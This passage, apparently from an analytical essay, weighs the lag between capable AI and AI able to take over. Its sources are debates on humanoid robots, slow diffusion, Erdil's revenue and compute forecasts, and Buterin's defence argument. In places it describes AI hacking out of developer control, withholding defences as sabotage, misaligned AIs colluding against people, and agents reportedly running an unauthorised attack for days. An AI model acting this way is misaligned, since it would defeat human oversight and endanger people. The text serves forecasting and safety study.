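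Far fewer are doing useful work. The International Federation of Robotics counted only about 7,000 humanoids sold for industrial and professional service use in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Many went to research institutions or companies collecting training data. Carmakers were testing fewer than 100 per factory. The research firm Counterpoint found that entertainment, data collection and research accounted for more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026.

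Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest he was wrong. The 2026 figures show such a rise, but it is weak evidence while so many of the robots are used for performances or data collection. Falling prices are better evidence for Cotra's view. The average cost of a humanoid from Unitree, a leading Chinese manufacturer, fell by 72% between 2023 and 2025, to about 166,000 yuan.

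Forecasts of humanoid robot production in 2030 range from Smart Analytics Global's 500,000 a year to Bank of America's 1.2 million. Compared with the same firms' forecasts for 2026, these imply that production will double every 13 to 16 months. If that continued after 2030 and no robots wore out, the world would have 10 million humanoids by about 2033 or 2034, and 100 million between about 2036 and 2039. So whether production is fast enough for Cotra's date depends heavily on how many robots self-sufficiency requires. She thinks it would take millions, while Lee talks about 100 million to a billion.

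Politics could slow the spread of humanoid robots. Chinese companies make nearly all the world's humanoids, and in July 2026 the United States banned imports of some of them and their components. American AI companies may therefore have to wait for American robot factories.

### Chip factories and distant mines

Even good robots would need to know how to do the work. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings prevent a fault in a particular machine.

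Cotra replies that AI companies have good reason to train AI on this knowledge before it is needed, since chip makers can't keep up with demand. She adds that more intelligent AI could work out what is missing by reading the textbooks, doing the job badly at first and experimenting. Lee isn't sure that automation would increase a chip factory's output much, because he expects machines already do most of the routine work there. He says he doesn't know the industry well enough to have a strong view.

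His example applies more to AIs that get rid of people too early than to a gradual handover. Under Cotra's definition, AI must already be doing the work before people disappear, so experts would have been there to correct it while it learned. But a handover could still leave gaps that nobody notices until something unusual breaks.

Collier raised the harder problem that a chip factory depends on thousands of other products, many of whose makers have much less to gain from automation. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle most of this work without separate training for every job. She compares these robots with language models, which learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time from very broad training.

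Lee thinks the physical world involves too many awkward tasks for this to happen quickly, such as cutting timber, climbing telephone poles and pulling cables through crawl spaces. Even if a robot can do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, a person still has to be there for the other 1%. An AI economy could avoid some of these jobs, since it wouldn't have to supply billions of human consumers, but it would still need metals, power and communications.

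### Driverless taxis and delivery robots

Lee bases much of his caution on machines that worked well but spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he went to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that bring people lunch at four miles an hour. He wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still far from common. Lee can't say exactly why, but he suspects maintenance costs, the engineering needed to make the robots more reliable, and low profit margins.

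In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks (2026) argues that people often confuse the speed of research with the speed of deployment. In 1987, he first attended a talk about a self-driving car on a German motorway. Thirty-nine years later, Waymo, the leading American driverless taxi company, has licences for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. Brooks thinks a technology needs more than 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the world economy.

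Only part of those 39 years is relevant to the takeoff lag. For most of that time, cars couldn't drive well enough, which Cotra thinks was mainly a software problem. A forecaster who starts the lag when AI matches people at cognitive tasks has already included that wait in the arrival date, so adding it to the lag would count it twice. Waymo's slow expansion since its software began to work is better evidence about the lag. So is Starship's slow expansion, because its robots were already useful when Lee saw them.

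Driverless taxis also still need people. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests for confirmation at unlit traffic lights that staff fell behind on replies, and waiting cars blocked junctions. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. The service wouldn't last long without people, even though it looks automated to its customers.

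Chip factories and power plants should be easier to automate in some ways. They keep the public out, and their owners could earn far more from extra AI chips than Starship can from delivering food. Complicated hardware can also scale up quickly. Brooks admits that he failed to foresee the rise of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose launches grew by 38% a year for eight years. But those launches doubled only about every 26 months, and the forecasts for humanoids require production to double 1.6 to 2 times as fast.

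### Adding the delays or overlapping them

Cotra told Lee that her ten-year forecast assumes that companies automate the physical and software parts of AI production in parallel, and that AI becomes much more intelligent. Many estimates of a long lag instead assume that serious work on robots starts only when the AI software is ready. These two assumptions can lead to very different dates, even if each part takes the same amount of time.

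Suppose, purely for illustration, that from 2026 it takes:

- 6 years to develop minds that can direct any physical job
- 4 years to design a durable robot with good enough hands
- 8 years to manufacture enough of them
- 5 years for AI to learn the specialised work in chip factories, mines and power plants
- 2 years for a final handover, after everything else is ready

| How the work proceeds | Total | Self-sufficient AI | Lag after the minds are ready in 2032 |
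|---|---|---|---|
| One step after another | 6 + 4 + 8 + 5 + 2 = 25 years | 2051 | 19 years |
| In parallel | longest of 6, (4 + 8) and 5, plus 2 = 14 years | 2040 | 8 years |
| In parallel, with today's robot bodies good enough | longest of 6, 8 and 5, plus 2 = 10 years | 2036 | 4 years |

Working in parallel saves 11 years, and already having adequate robot bodies saves another four. Cotra's date therefore depends heavily on her view that robots mainly lack good minds.

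Lee expects mass production to take 10 to 20 years from a working prototype. Replacing the 8 years in the parallel case with 15 gives 2047, close to the earliest date he finds plausible. His median of 2076 would require the prototype to take 33 years instead of 4. So unless he expects other long delays as well, his forecast depends less on slow mass production than on his doubt that anyone will soon build a body as capable, cheap and durable as a person's.

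Parallel work also changes how the lag relates to the arrival date. If the minds in the middle row took nine years instead of six, self-sufficient AI would still arrive in 2040, because manufacturing takes longer, and the lag would shrink from eight years to five. Later arrival of the minds would then mean a shorter lag, the opposite of the pattern Lifland expects for superintelligence. Similarly, faster progress in software wouldn't necessarily bring self-sufficiency any closer. The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* notes that by March 2026 Cotra had written that she had underestimated AI capabilities again, but that alone is little evidence about robots.

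But the tracks aren't independent, because better AI could speed up robot design and manufacturing. Cotra's later post relies more on this effect. She expects automated research to produce AI that learns physical skills from far less data. Companies would then mainly have to deploy it and make enough robots. If capable AI halved the time needed for every later step, even the sequential version would finish in about 2041 or 2042.

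### A route through biology

Cotra thinks AI might become self-sufficient without first building a huge robot workforce. A superintelligent system could direct people and robots in laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. These machines could grow from common materials and wouldn't need today's chain of mines and factories.

Lee sees biology more as a reason for delay. People can build aeroplanes but not a mechanical bird that lands on a branch and uses as little energy as a real one. Steel and plastic may never match a hand that heals after a cut. He thinks a clever enough AI would probably find a solution eventually, but it might need a new kind of technology that takes decades to develop.

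Self-sufficient AI would arrive by whichever route finished first, so even an unlikely shortcut raises the probability of an early date. If the robot route had a 40% chance of succeeding by 2036 and the biological route had an independent 15% chance, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 49%. Neither Cotra nor Lee gave separate probabilities for the two routes, though Cotra says she finds it hard to justify a very low one for the biological route. There is much less evidence about that route than about robots, so a forecaster's estimate depends mostly on how quickly they expect superintelligence to invent new technology.

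### How many people an AI economy would still need

Cotra and Lee also discussed a weaker milestone, an economy in which AI makes the decisions and people do the remaining physical tasks. The workers would wear cameras and earpieces, and AI would tell them what to do. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

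Cotra and Lee disagree about how many human workers AI would need. Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people, but thinks the number could plausibly fall to thousands if millions of robots did most of the physical work. Lee doesn't find that plausible. He once suggested tens of millions, and later said he didn't know whether it would be millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

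If 30 million people are necessary now, automating 99.99% of their work would leave the equivalent of 3,000 full-time jobs. But the remaining work might be spread over 100,000 mines, power stations and other sites. If each site needed one person on duty at all times, and it took five people to cover the shifts, the AIs would still depend on 500,000 people. This is why Lee's point about Chile matters. The number of people needed stops falling in proportion to automation once each site is down to its last few workers, unless they can travel between sites or robots can replace them completely.

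A forecast of when AI could take over may depend more on how many people AIs still need than on when they become fully self-sufficient. Cotra points out that once AIs need only thousands or hundreds of people, they could rely on a small group of coerced or willing helpers. She wants researchers to map the whole production chain, work out how many humans could die today without affecting the AIs, and track how that number changes.

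## Narayanan, Kapoor and Erdil: slow diffusion and broad automation

Lee's caution about robots comes partly from watching useful machines spread slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI as a whole to spread slowly too. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI's effects will unfold over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a technology they call normal can still bring enormous change.

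Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, also expects a wait of decades, but mainly for AI to become able to do people's jobs. Most of the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe come after that point. A forecaster who adds the two delays together has to check that they haven't counted the same obstacle twice.

### From a new method to everyday use

Progress in AI methods is only the first stage of the process Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate the stages with software. A language model is a new method, and a code editor that uses it is a product. Early adopters then make simple apps with the editor. Much later, people may adapt so thoroughly that everyone has highly personalised software. Each stage has its own speed limit. A model's test scores don't show whether a product that uses it will be good.

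Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. In earlier research, they listed about 50 ways institutions use statistical predictions, such as how likely a defendant is to reoffend, to make decisions about individuals. Most of these systems used simple, decades-old methods, and none used modern AI. One reason is that complex models can fail in ways their developers didn't test for. Epic, a maker of hospital software, had a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals.

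Radiology shows how a profession can adopt AI without handing over its work. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology. The clinic also employs 55% more radiologists than it did nine years earlier, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists.

Slow adoption can also hold back the methods, because some problems appear only in use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* gives the example of Waymo's driverless taxis, which crowded into a parking lot one night and kept honking at one another. Developers had to put self-driving cars on the road to collect such experience, improve the software and then try it on more roads. Narayanan and Kapoor say this took over two decades because safety limited how much each round could expand on the last.

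The AI Futures Project replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so learning to drive doesn't inherently take decades. In its view, self-driving cars needed so much practice because AI learns inefficiently, and future AI may not. This is a good reply about learning, but it doesn't cover the time that regulators, insurers and passengers take to trust a car that already drives well.

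Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. A highly intelligent system with no access to money, machines or people has little power. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so AI can't remove them just by improving its own design. An intelligence explosion inside a data centre would therefore leave most of the obstacles they describe in place.

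### A lag of decades with no clear starting date

Narayanan and Kapoor don't give a date for takeover capability, and they reject the idea of a single AGI threshold from which to measure a lag. They wrote in the subtitle of their May 2025 post *AGI is not a milestone* that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. The formula T = A + L fits their position only loosely, because in their view each use of AI has its own starting date and delay, and AI's power grows as people allow it to do more.

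Other writers have tried to work out what delay Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. A review in Jotwell, an online legal scholarship journal, takes them to mean that much more innovation and diffusion must happen before AGI or catastrophic risk. The forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reads Narayanan as expecting a gradual path to something like AGI over the next few decades. The AI Futures Project starts from an analogy in the essay, which says that people at the dawn of the Industrial Revolution could not usefully have tried to predict electricity. Electrification came 50 to 100 years after industrialisation, so the project guesses at a similar wait before AI goes beyond the essay's "normal" world. It stresses that this is only a guess, and that Narayanan and Kapoor might mean 25 years or 200.

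To represent Narayanan and Kapoor's view, a forecaster could use a lag of 20 to 50 years between the first AI that can do most cognitive work and AI with wide control over the economy. But Narayanan and Kapoor say that their framework may eventually need revising, and that they can't usefully predict what comes after the period it describes. So a lag of 40 years, for example, would be a reconstruction of their view and shouldn't be treated as a forecast they made.

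### What steam, electricity and computers suggest

The usual evidence for long delays comes from earlier general-purpose technologies. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam power raised British productivity only after 1830, about sixty years after James Watt patented his engine. Businesses had to move workers into factories to make full use of steam, and later had to rearrange production lines for electricity and office work for computers.

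An online wiki page, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, dates electric motors to the 1880s and the resulting gains in factory productivity to the 1920s, a delay of about 40 years. The delay was shorter for computers. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, but American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s.

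These delays are a better guide to economic growth than to takeover. Crafts attributed the slow gains from steam partly to the small size of the industries that used it. A technology can transform an industry that is too small to affect the national average, and AI companies could be such an industry.

The same applies to forecasts of AI's effect on growth. The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which machines take over more and more tasks, but the tasks people still do hold back production. Automation accelerates growth, yet output is only 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration. If they are right, economic statistics might look ordinary for decades, whether or not AI had gained control of a company's servers or a country's drones.

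Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, ask whether generative AI will be more like the light bulb, the dynamo or the microscope. The light bulb raised productivity growth only until most buildings had electric light. Other inventions have longer-lasting effects, including those that, like the microscope, help people make further discoveries. AI that mainly worked like a microscope could advance quickly in a few laboratories while the rest of the economy barely changed.

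### How fast AI is spreading now

People have taken up generative AI faster than they took up personal computers. By August 2024, less than two years after the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults used generative AI, while personal computers reached 20% in three years. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this comparison doesn't account for how much cheaper it is to try a chatbot. Most people also used AI so little that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

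Firms are adopting AI more gradually. On the same US Census Bureau question, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. At that pace, six percentage points a year, it would reach 90% in late 2037. If adoption instead follows the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies, it would reach 90% around 2035. The figure measures how many firms use AI, but not how much of their work it does or what decisions they let it make.

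Adoption inside AI companies is much higher. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The two measures aren't directly comparable, since one is a share of firms and the other is a share of code at a single firm that sells the product. But they show why a national average is a poor estimate of how quickly an AI developer will let AI do its work.

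Some professionals have also adopted AI quickly without waiting for their institutions. The AI Futures Project cites surveys in which 76% of doctors said they had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor studied tools that a hospital had to buy, install and explain to its staff, whereas a doctor can type a question into a chatbot.

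These figures are some evidence against the claim that people avoid AI in high-stakes work. They don't show that people have given up control, because a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still decides what to prescribe. AI that advises many people could influence a lot of decisions, but only if those people follow its advice.

### Erdil's twenty years to automated remote work

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gives a median of about 20 years until AI can fully automate remote work, meaning the jobs people can do from home. He wrote in April 2025, so his median date is about 2045. He gives a 30% chance that AI will be able to do this within ten years.

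His first argument is based on extrapolating revenue. He estimates that remote workers worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year, and treats that as the revenue the AI industry would have if it replaced them all. He uses Nvidia's sales to track the industry because Nvidia publishes reliable figures and supplies most AI developers. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years.

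Erdil thinks growth will slow before then. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from less than $1 billion to $800 billion, but adjusted for inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. He prefers a forecast in which growth slows by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

The slowdown matters a great deal. The table is a rough version of his calculation. It starts with $100 billion, about what buyers spent on Nvidia's AI chips in 2024, and assumes the first doubling takes a year.

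| Fall in growth rate with each doubling | Years to reach $20 trillion |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 20% | 18 |
| 30% | 33 |
| 50% | about 200 |

Erdil's 20 years falls between the results for 20% and 30% slowdowns. He says any slowdown would be enough to support multi-decade timelines, but on these numbers a 10% slowdown adds only about three years. Nvidia's revenue growth has also sped up since he wrote, and its revenue more than doubled in the year to July 2026. The slowdown he expected is therefore not yet visible, though this doesn't refute him, since internet companies had a decade of doublings before they slowed.

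The $20 trillion threshold may also be too high. If competition between AI companies pushed the price of AI labour down to a tenth of human wages, AI could replace every remote worker for $2 trillion a year, and revenue would need to double about three fewer times to reach that level.

Erdil's second argument is about computing power. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at the research tasks he considered, which require planning and many steps. He attributes this to Moravec's paradox, the observation that the things people do effortlessly are often the hardest for machines. He therefore expects that AI that can do every remote job will at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaces.

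Erdil calculates that in 20 years, spending $10 trillion a year could buy 10²⁶ FLOP per second, about ten times as much as all human brains provide if each brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. All of Nvidia's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 provided about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, equivalent to only 4 million brains.

Four million AI workers would be too few to do the world's remote work. But by Karnofsky's argument, a few million capable AIs working together might be able to overpower humanity, especially with help from inside a government. Erdil's computing argument is therefore stronger evidence about when AI will dominate the economy than about when it could take over.

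### Broad automation before automated research

Many forecasts of a short lag assume that AI automates its own research long before it can do most other jobs. Erdil and Matthew Barnett dispute this in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They were partly responding to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes research as central to AI's benefits.

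According to the summary in *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, Erdil and Barnett point out that research and development has accounted for only about 20% of past growth in labour productivity. They also think a researcher's job is hard to automate, because most of it isn't pure reasoning. Researchers have to pursue a project for months, deal with many kinds of messy information and remember what happened earlier. AI that can do all this should be able to do most other jobs too, and those jobs are worth far more in total.

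The first point concerns economic value, which may not matter much for takeover. Research could account for only a fifth of growth and still lead to the AI that takes control. The second point bears directly on the lag. If AI becomes able to do research and accounting at about the same time, there is no long period in which a company has automated research but the rest of the economy still runs without AI.

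Erdil also doubts that automated researchers could do much without more chips for experiments, a problem Davidson had to address in his models. He gives only about a 10% chance that, within a decade of his writing, AI algorithms will improve ten times as fast as before for at least a few months without the stock of chips more than doubling. He admits that his arguments for this are not very strong, and thinks that if they fail, such a speedup is about as likely as not.

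Erdil does expect explosive growth eventually. Once AI has automated much of the economy, it can help build more chips, power stations and factories, which make more AI possible. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, his median date for American economic growth above 5% a year was about 2055 to 2060.

### Counting each obstacle once

Erdil's 2045 estimate is mostly an arrival date. Because he bases it on revenue and the number of chips needed to run AI workers, it already includes much of the time firms would take to put AI to work. If the forecast starts from an earlier milestone, such as automated AI research, the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe belong in the lag. The table shows where each obstacle goes.

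| Obstacle | Starting from automated AI research | Starting from Erdil's automation of remote work |
|---|---|---|
| AI can't yet do most office jobs | Lag | Already in the arrival date |
| There are too few chips to run enough AI workers | Lag | Already in the arrival date |
| Firms have to reorganise office work | Lag | Mostly in the arrival date |
| Someone has to build robots and factories | Lag | Lag |
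| People refuse to give AI control of weapons or infrastructure | Lag | Lag |

Adding a 30-year diffusion lag to 2045 would give 2075 but count the reorganisation of offices twice. Forecasters can also err in the other direction by taking METR's 2032 date for automated AI research and using Erdil's views to argue for slow progress afterwards. Erdil doesn't think AI research is much easier to automate than other remote work, so he would probably reject the 2032 date too.

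The lag to add after 2045 depends on what a takeover requires. AIs that had replaced every remote worker would already run banks, software companies, most government offices and much of the planning for industry and war. If that is enough for a takeover, the lag is close to zero, and Erdil's numbers imply a 30% chance of takeover capability by 2035 and 50% by 2045. If the AIs also needed ten years to build robots, the chance by 2045 would fall to 30%. These probabilities are lower than Lifland's for the same dates, but many people would still find them alarming.

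### Whether a takeover needs the whole economy

The strongest reply to slow diffusion is that an AI takeover might require adoption by only a few institutions. The AI Futures Project says its scenario depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, the government (especially politicians and their staff) and the military. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own products. They could automate their research and reach superintelligence just as quickly if hospitals and insurers ignored AI completely. The project also expects superintelligence to help remove later obstacles, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape.

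The project cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI every day or several times a week. It also notes that in July 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, more than a year earlier than in *AI 2027*. This is evidence that governments want to use AI, but it doesn't show how much authority they will give it, because office workers can use a chatbot every day in a department that never lets AI move money or give orders.

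Someone can expect AI to spread slowly through most of the economy and still expect a short lag between AGI and takeover capability. Disagreement about the lag depends less on how fast AI spreads in general than on which institutions it would have to spread to. Suppose AGI arrives in 2032, and takeover capability follows two years later if AI only has to spread to a few institutions, or 30 years later if it has to spread through the whole economy. Someone who gives the short route a 30% chance should give a 30% chance of takeover capability by 2034. Using only the average lag of about 22 years would give a date of about 2054 and leave out that chance.

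### Access and oversight

Narayanan and Kapoor would say that even the short route depends on what people let AI do. They recommend auditing AI before and during use, monitoring it as it works, and following the principle of least privilege, a computer security rule that gives each program only the access it needs. An AI that writes code for a company doesn't need to be able to change its own monitoring software or copy itself to outside servers.

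Oversight is a real obstacle, but AI companies may not enforce it well. They want AI to do as much research as possible, and research agents need broad access to code, computing power and often the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated OpenAI agents that had carried out an attack for days without permission. AI companies should be better than anyone else at restricting their own systems, so this failure is some evidence that oversight alone would not cause a long lag. But people did discover the attack, and a company that learns from such failures might tighten its controls before it builds more capable AI.

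The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is close to human level, because they give people time to find better solutions. It expects them to fail against superintelligence, and compares relying on them to using ordinary password security against a national intelligence agency. If that is right, oversight lengthens the lag only if AI stays near human level for some time. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that it will, because they predict that AI research will be automated gradually, with no point when self-improvement takes over.

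Another problem with using their diffusion argument to predict a long lag before AI becomes dangerous is that Kapoor and Narayanan base only their economic predictions on it, as they explain in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Their argument about misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. They write that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI.

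They have human attackers in mind, but the point would also apply to an AI that hacked its way out of its developer's control. Slow diffusion might even make things worse, because hospitals, schools, power grids and small government agencies would be slow to adopt AI to protect themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan say these institutions are already poorly defended and that the transition won't be smooth by default.

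They are nevertheless fairly optimistic about defence. For years, free programs have let anyone find security flaws on a scale no human could match. These programs have mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems better and can fix the flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan think publicly available AI is at most a few months behind the best private models, so defenders should soon have similar tools. They want governments to invest in security testing, rewards for people who report flaws, and checks on orders for synthetic DNA and other biological materials.

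### Buterin's case for defenders with AI

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a similar argument about takeover itself in a July 2025 essay, which Kokotajlo (2025) reposted with comments as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Buterin accepts the AI 2027 scenario's fast progress for the sake of argument. He objects that, in the scenario, the leading AI gains enormous power while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though it includes a cure for ageing by 2029.

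He tests this on the biological weapons that kill most of humanity in *AI 2027*. Better ventilation, air filters and ultraviolet light might reduce the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4. Immediate detection of infections, so that people could isolate, might reduce it by another factor of 3, and treatments that strengthen the immune system by another 1.5. Together these measures would reduce transmission by a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. An attack would probably still be terrible, but an AI that expected to kill only part of humanity might decide not to risk it.

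Buterin says that such defences would work only under three conditions:

- Local authorities run physical security, and the leading AI doesn't control them all.
- The leading AI can't disable everyone's defences at once by hacking them.
- It doesn't control information so completely that nobody tries to defend themselves.

He thinks people could meet all three. AI could find the flaws in important software before release, which would eventually give defenders the advantage. People could also run their own AI on their devices to warn them about manipulation. For the most important decisions, it might be enough if politicians, officials and key employees of AI companies had such help.

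Buterin's argument relies on much faster diffusion than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Someone would have to install filters and sensors in buildings all over the world within a few years. Buterin replies that if the best AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-best AI can install some sensors. This is reasonable if the second-best AI is free to help. But a forecaster can't assume that these defences spread quickly while everything else is adopted slowly. If AI spreads slowly, it has less access, but the defences are also weaker.

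Kokotajlo agrees that the result might be a messy war instead of the quick victory in his scenario, but he doubts there would be a trustworthy second-best AI. By 2028 in the scenario, the leading company has bought, joined or outcompeted its rivals, and its AI could quietly fail to develop any defences that threatened its plans. Stopping one biological attack also wouldn't be enough, because independent countries would still have to withstand the robot army that the leading AI was building in the United States and China.

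In the same discussion, Davidson suggests a way to catch an AI that withholds defences. A company could ask it for the 50 most promising ideas, ask human experts for their own list, and become suspicious if the experts listed a good idea that the AI had left out. Kokotajlo thinks the company would struggle to tell sabotage from an ordinary difference of opinion. Davidson concedes that a company probably wouldn't put in that much effort.

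They also disagree about how close behind the second-best AI must be. Kokotajlo fears that a six-month lead would be too large, while Davidson thinks defenders could tolerate it because the attacker would need years to build physical infrastructure. The answer depends partly on takeoff speed. If a software explosion compressed three years of progress into one, a six-month lead would equal 18 months of progress at today's pace. If it compressed ten years into one, the same lead would equal five years.

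Having several companies with similar AIs wouldn't guarantee protection either. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, expects that if all the AIs were misaligned, they would probably cooperate against people and divide the gains. Davidson replies that people could offer one AI a better deal for exposing the others, and could use the law to make their promises to it credible. Finnveden thinks that even if such offers could prevent a takeover, people probably wouldn't make them.

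Buterin says his arguments become stronger if AI takes longer to arrive, and Kokotajlo agrees, since people would have more time to build defences. This is another reason to expect a longer lag if AI arrives later, but only if people use the extra years to build those defences. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the American government's record on this so far as underwhelming.
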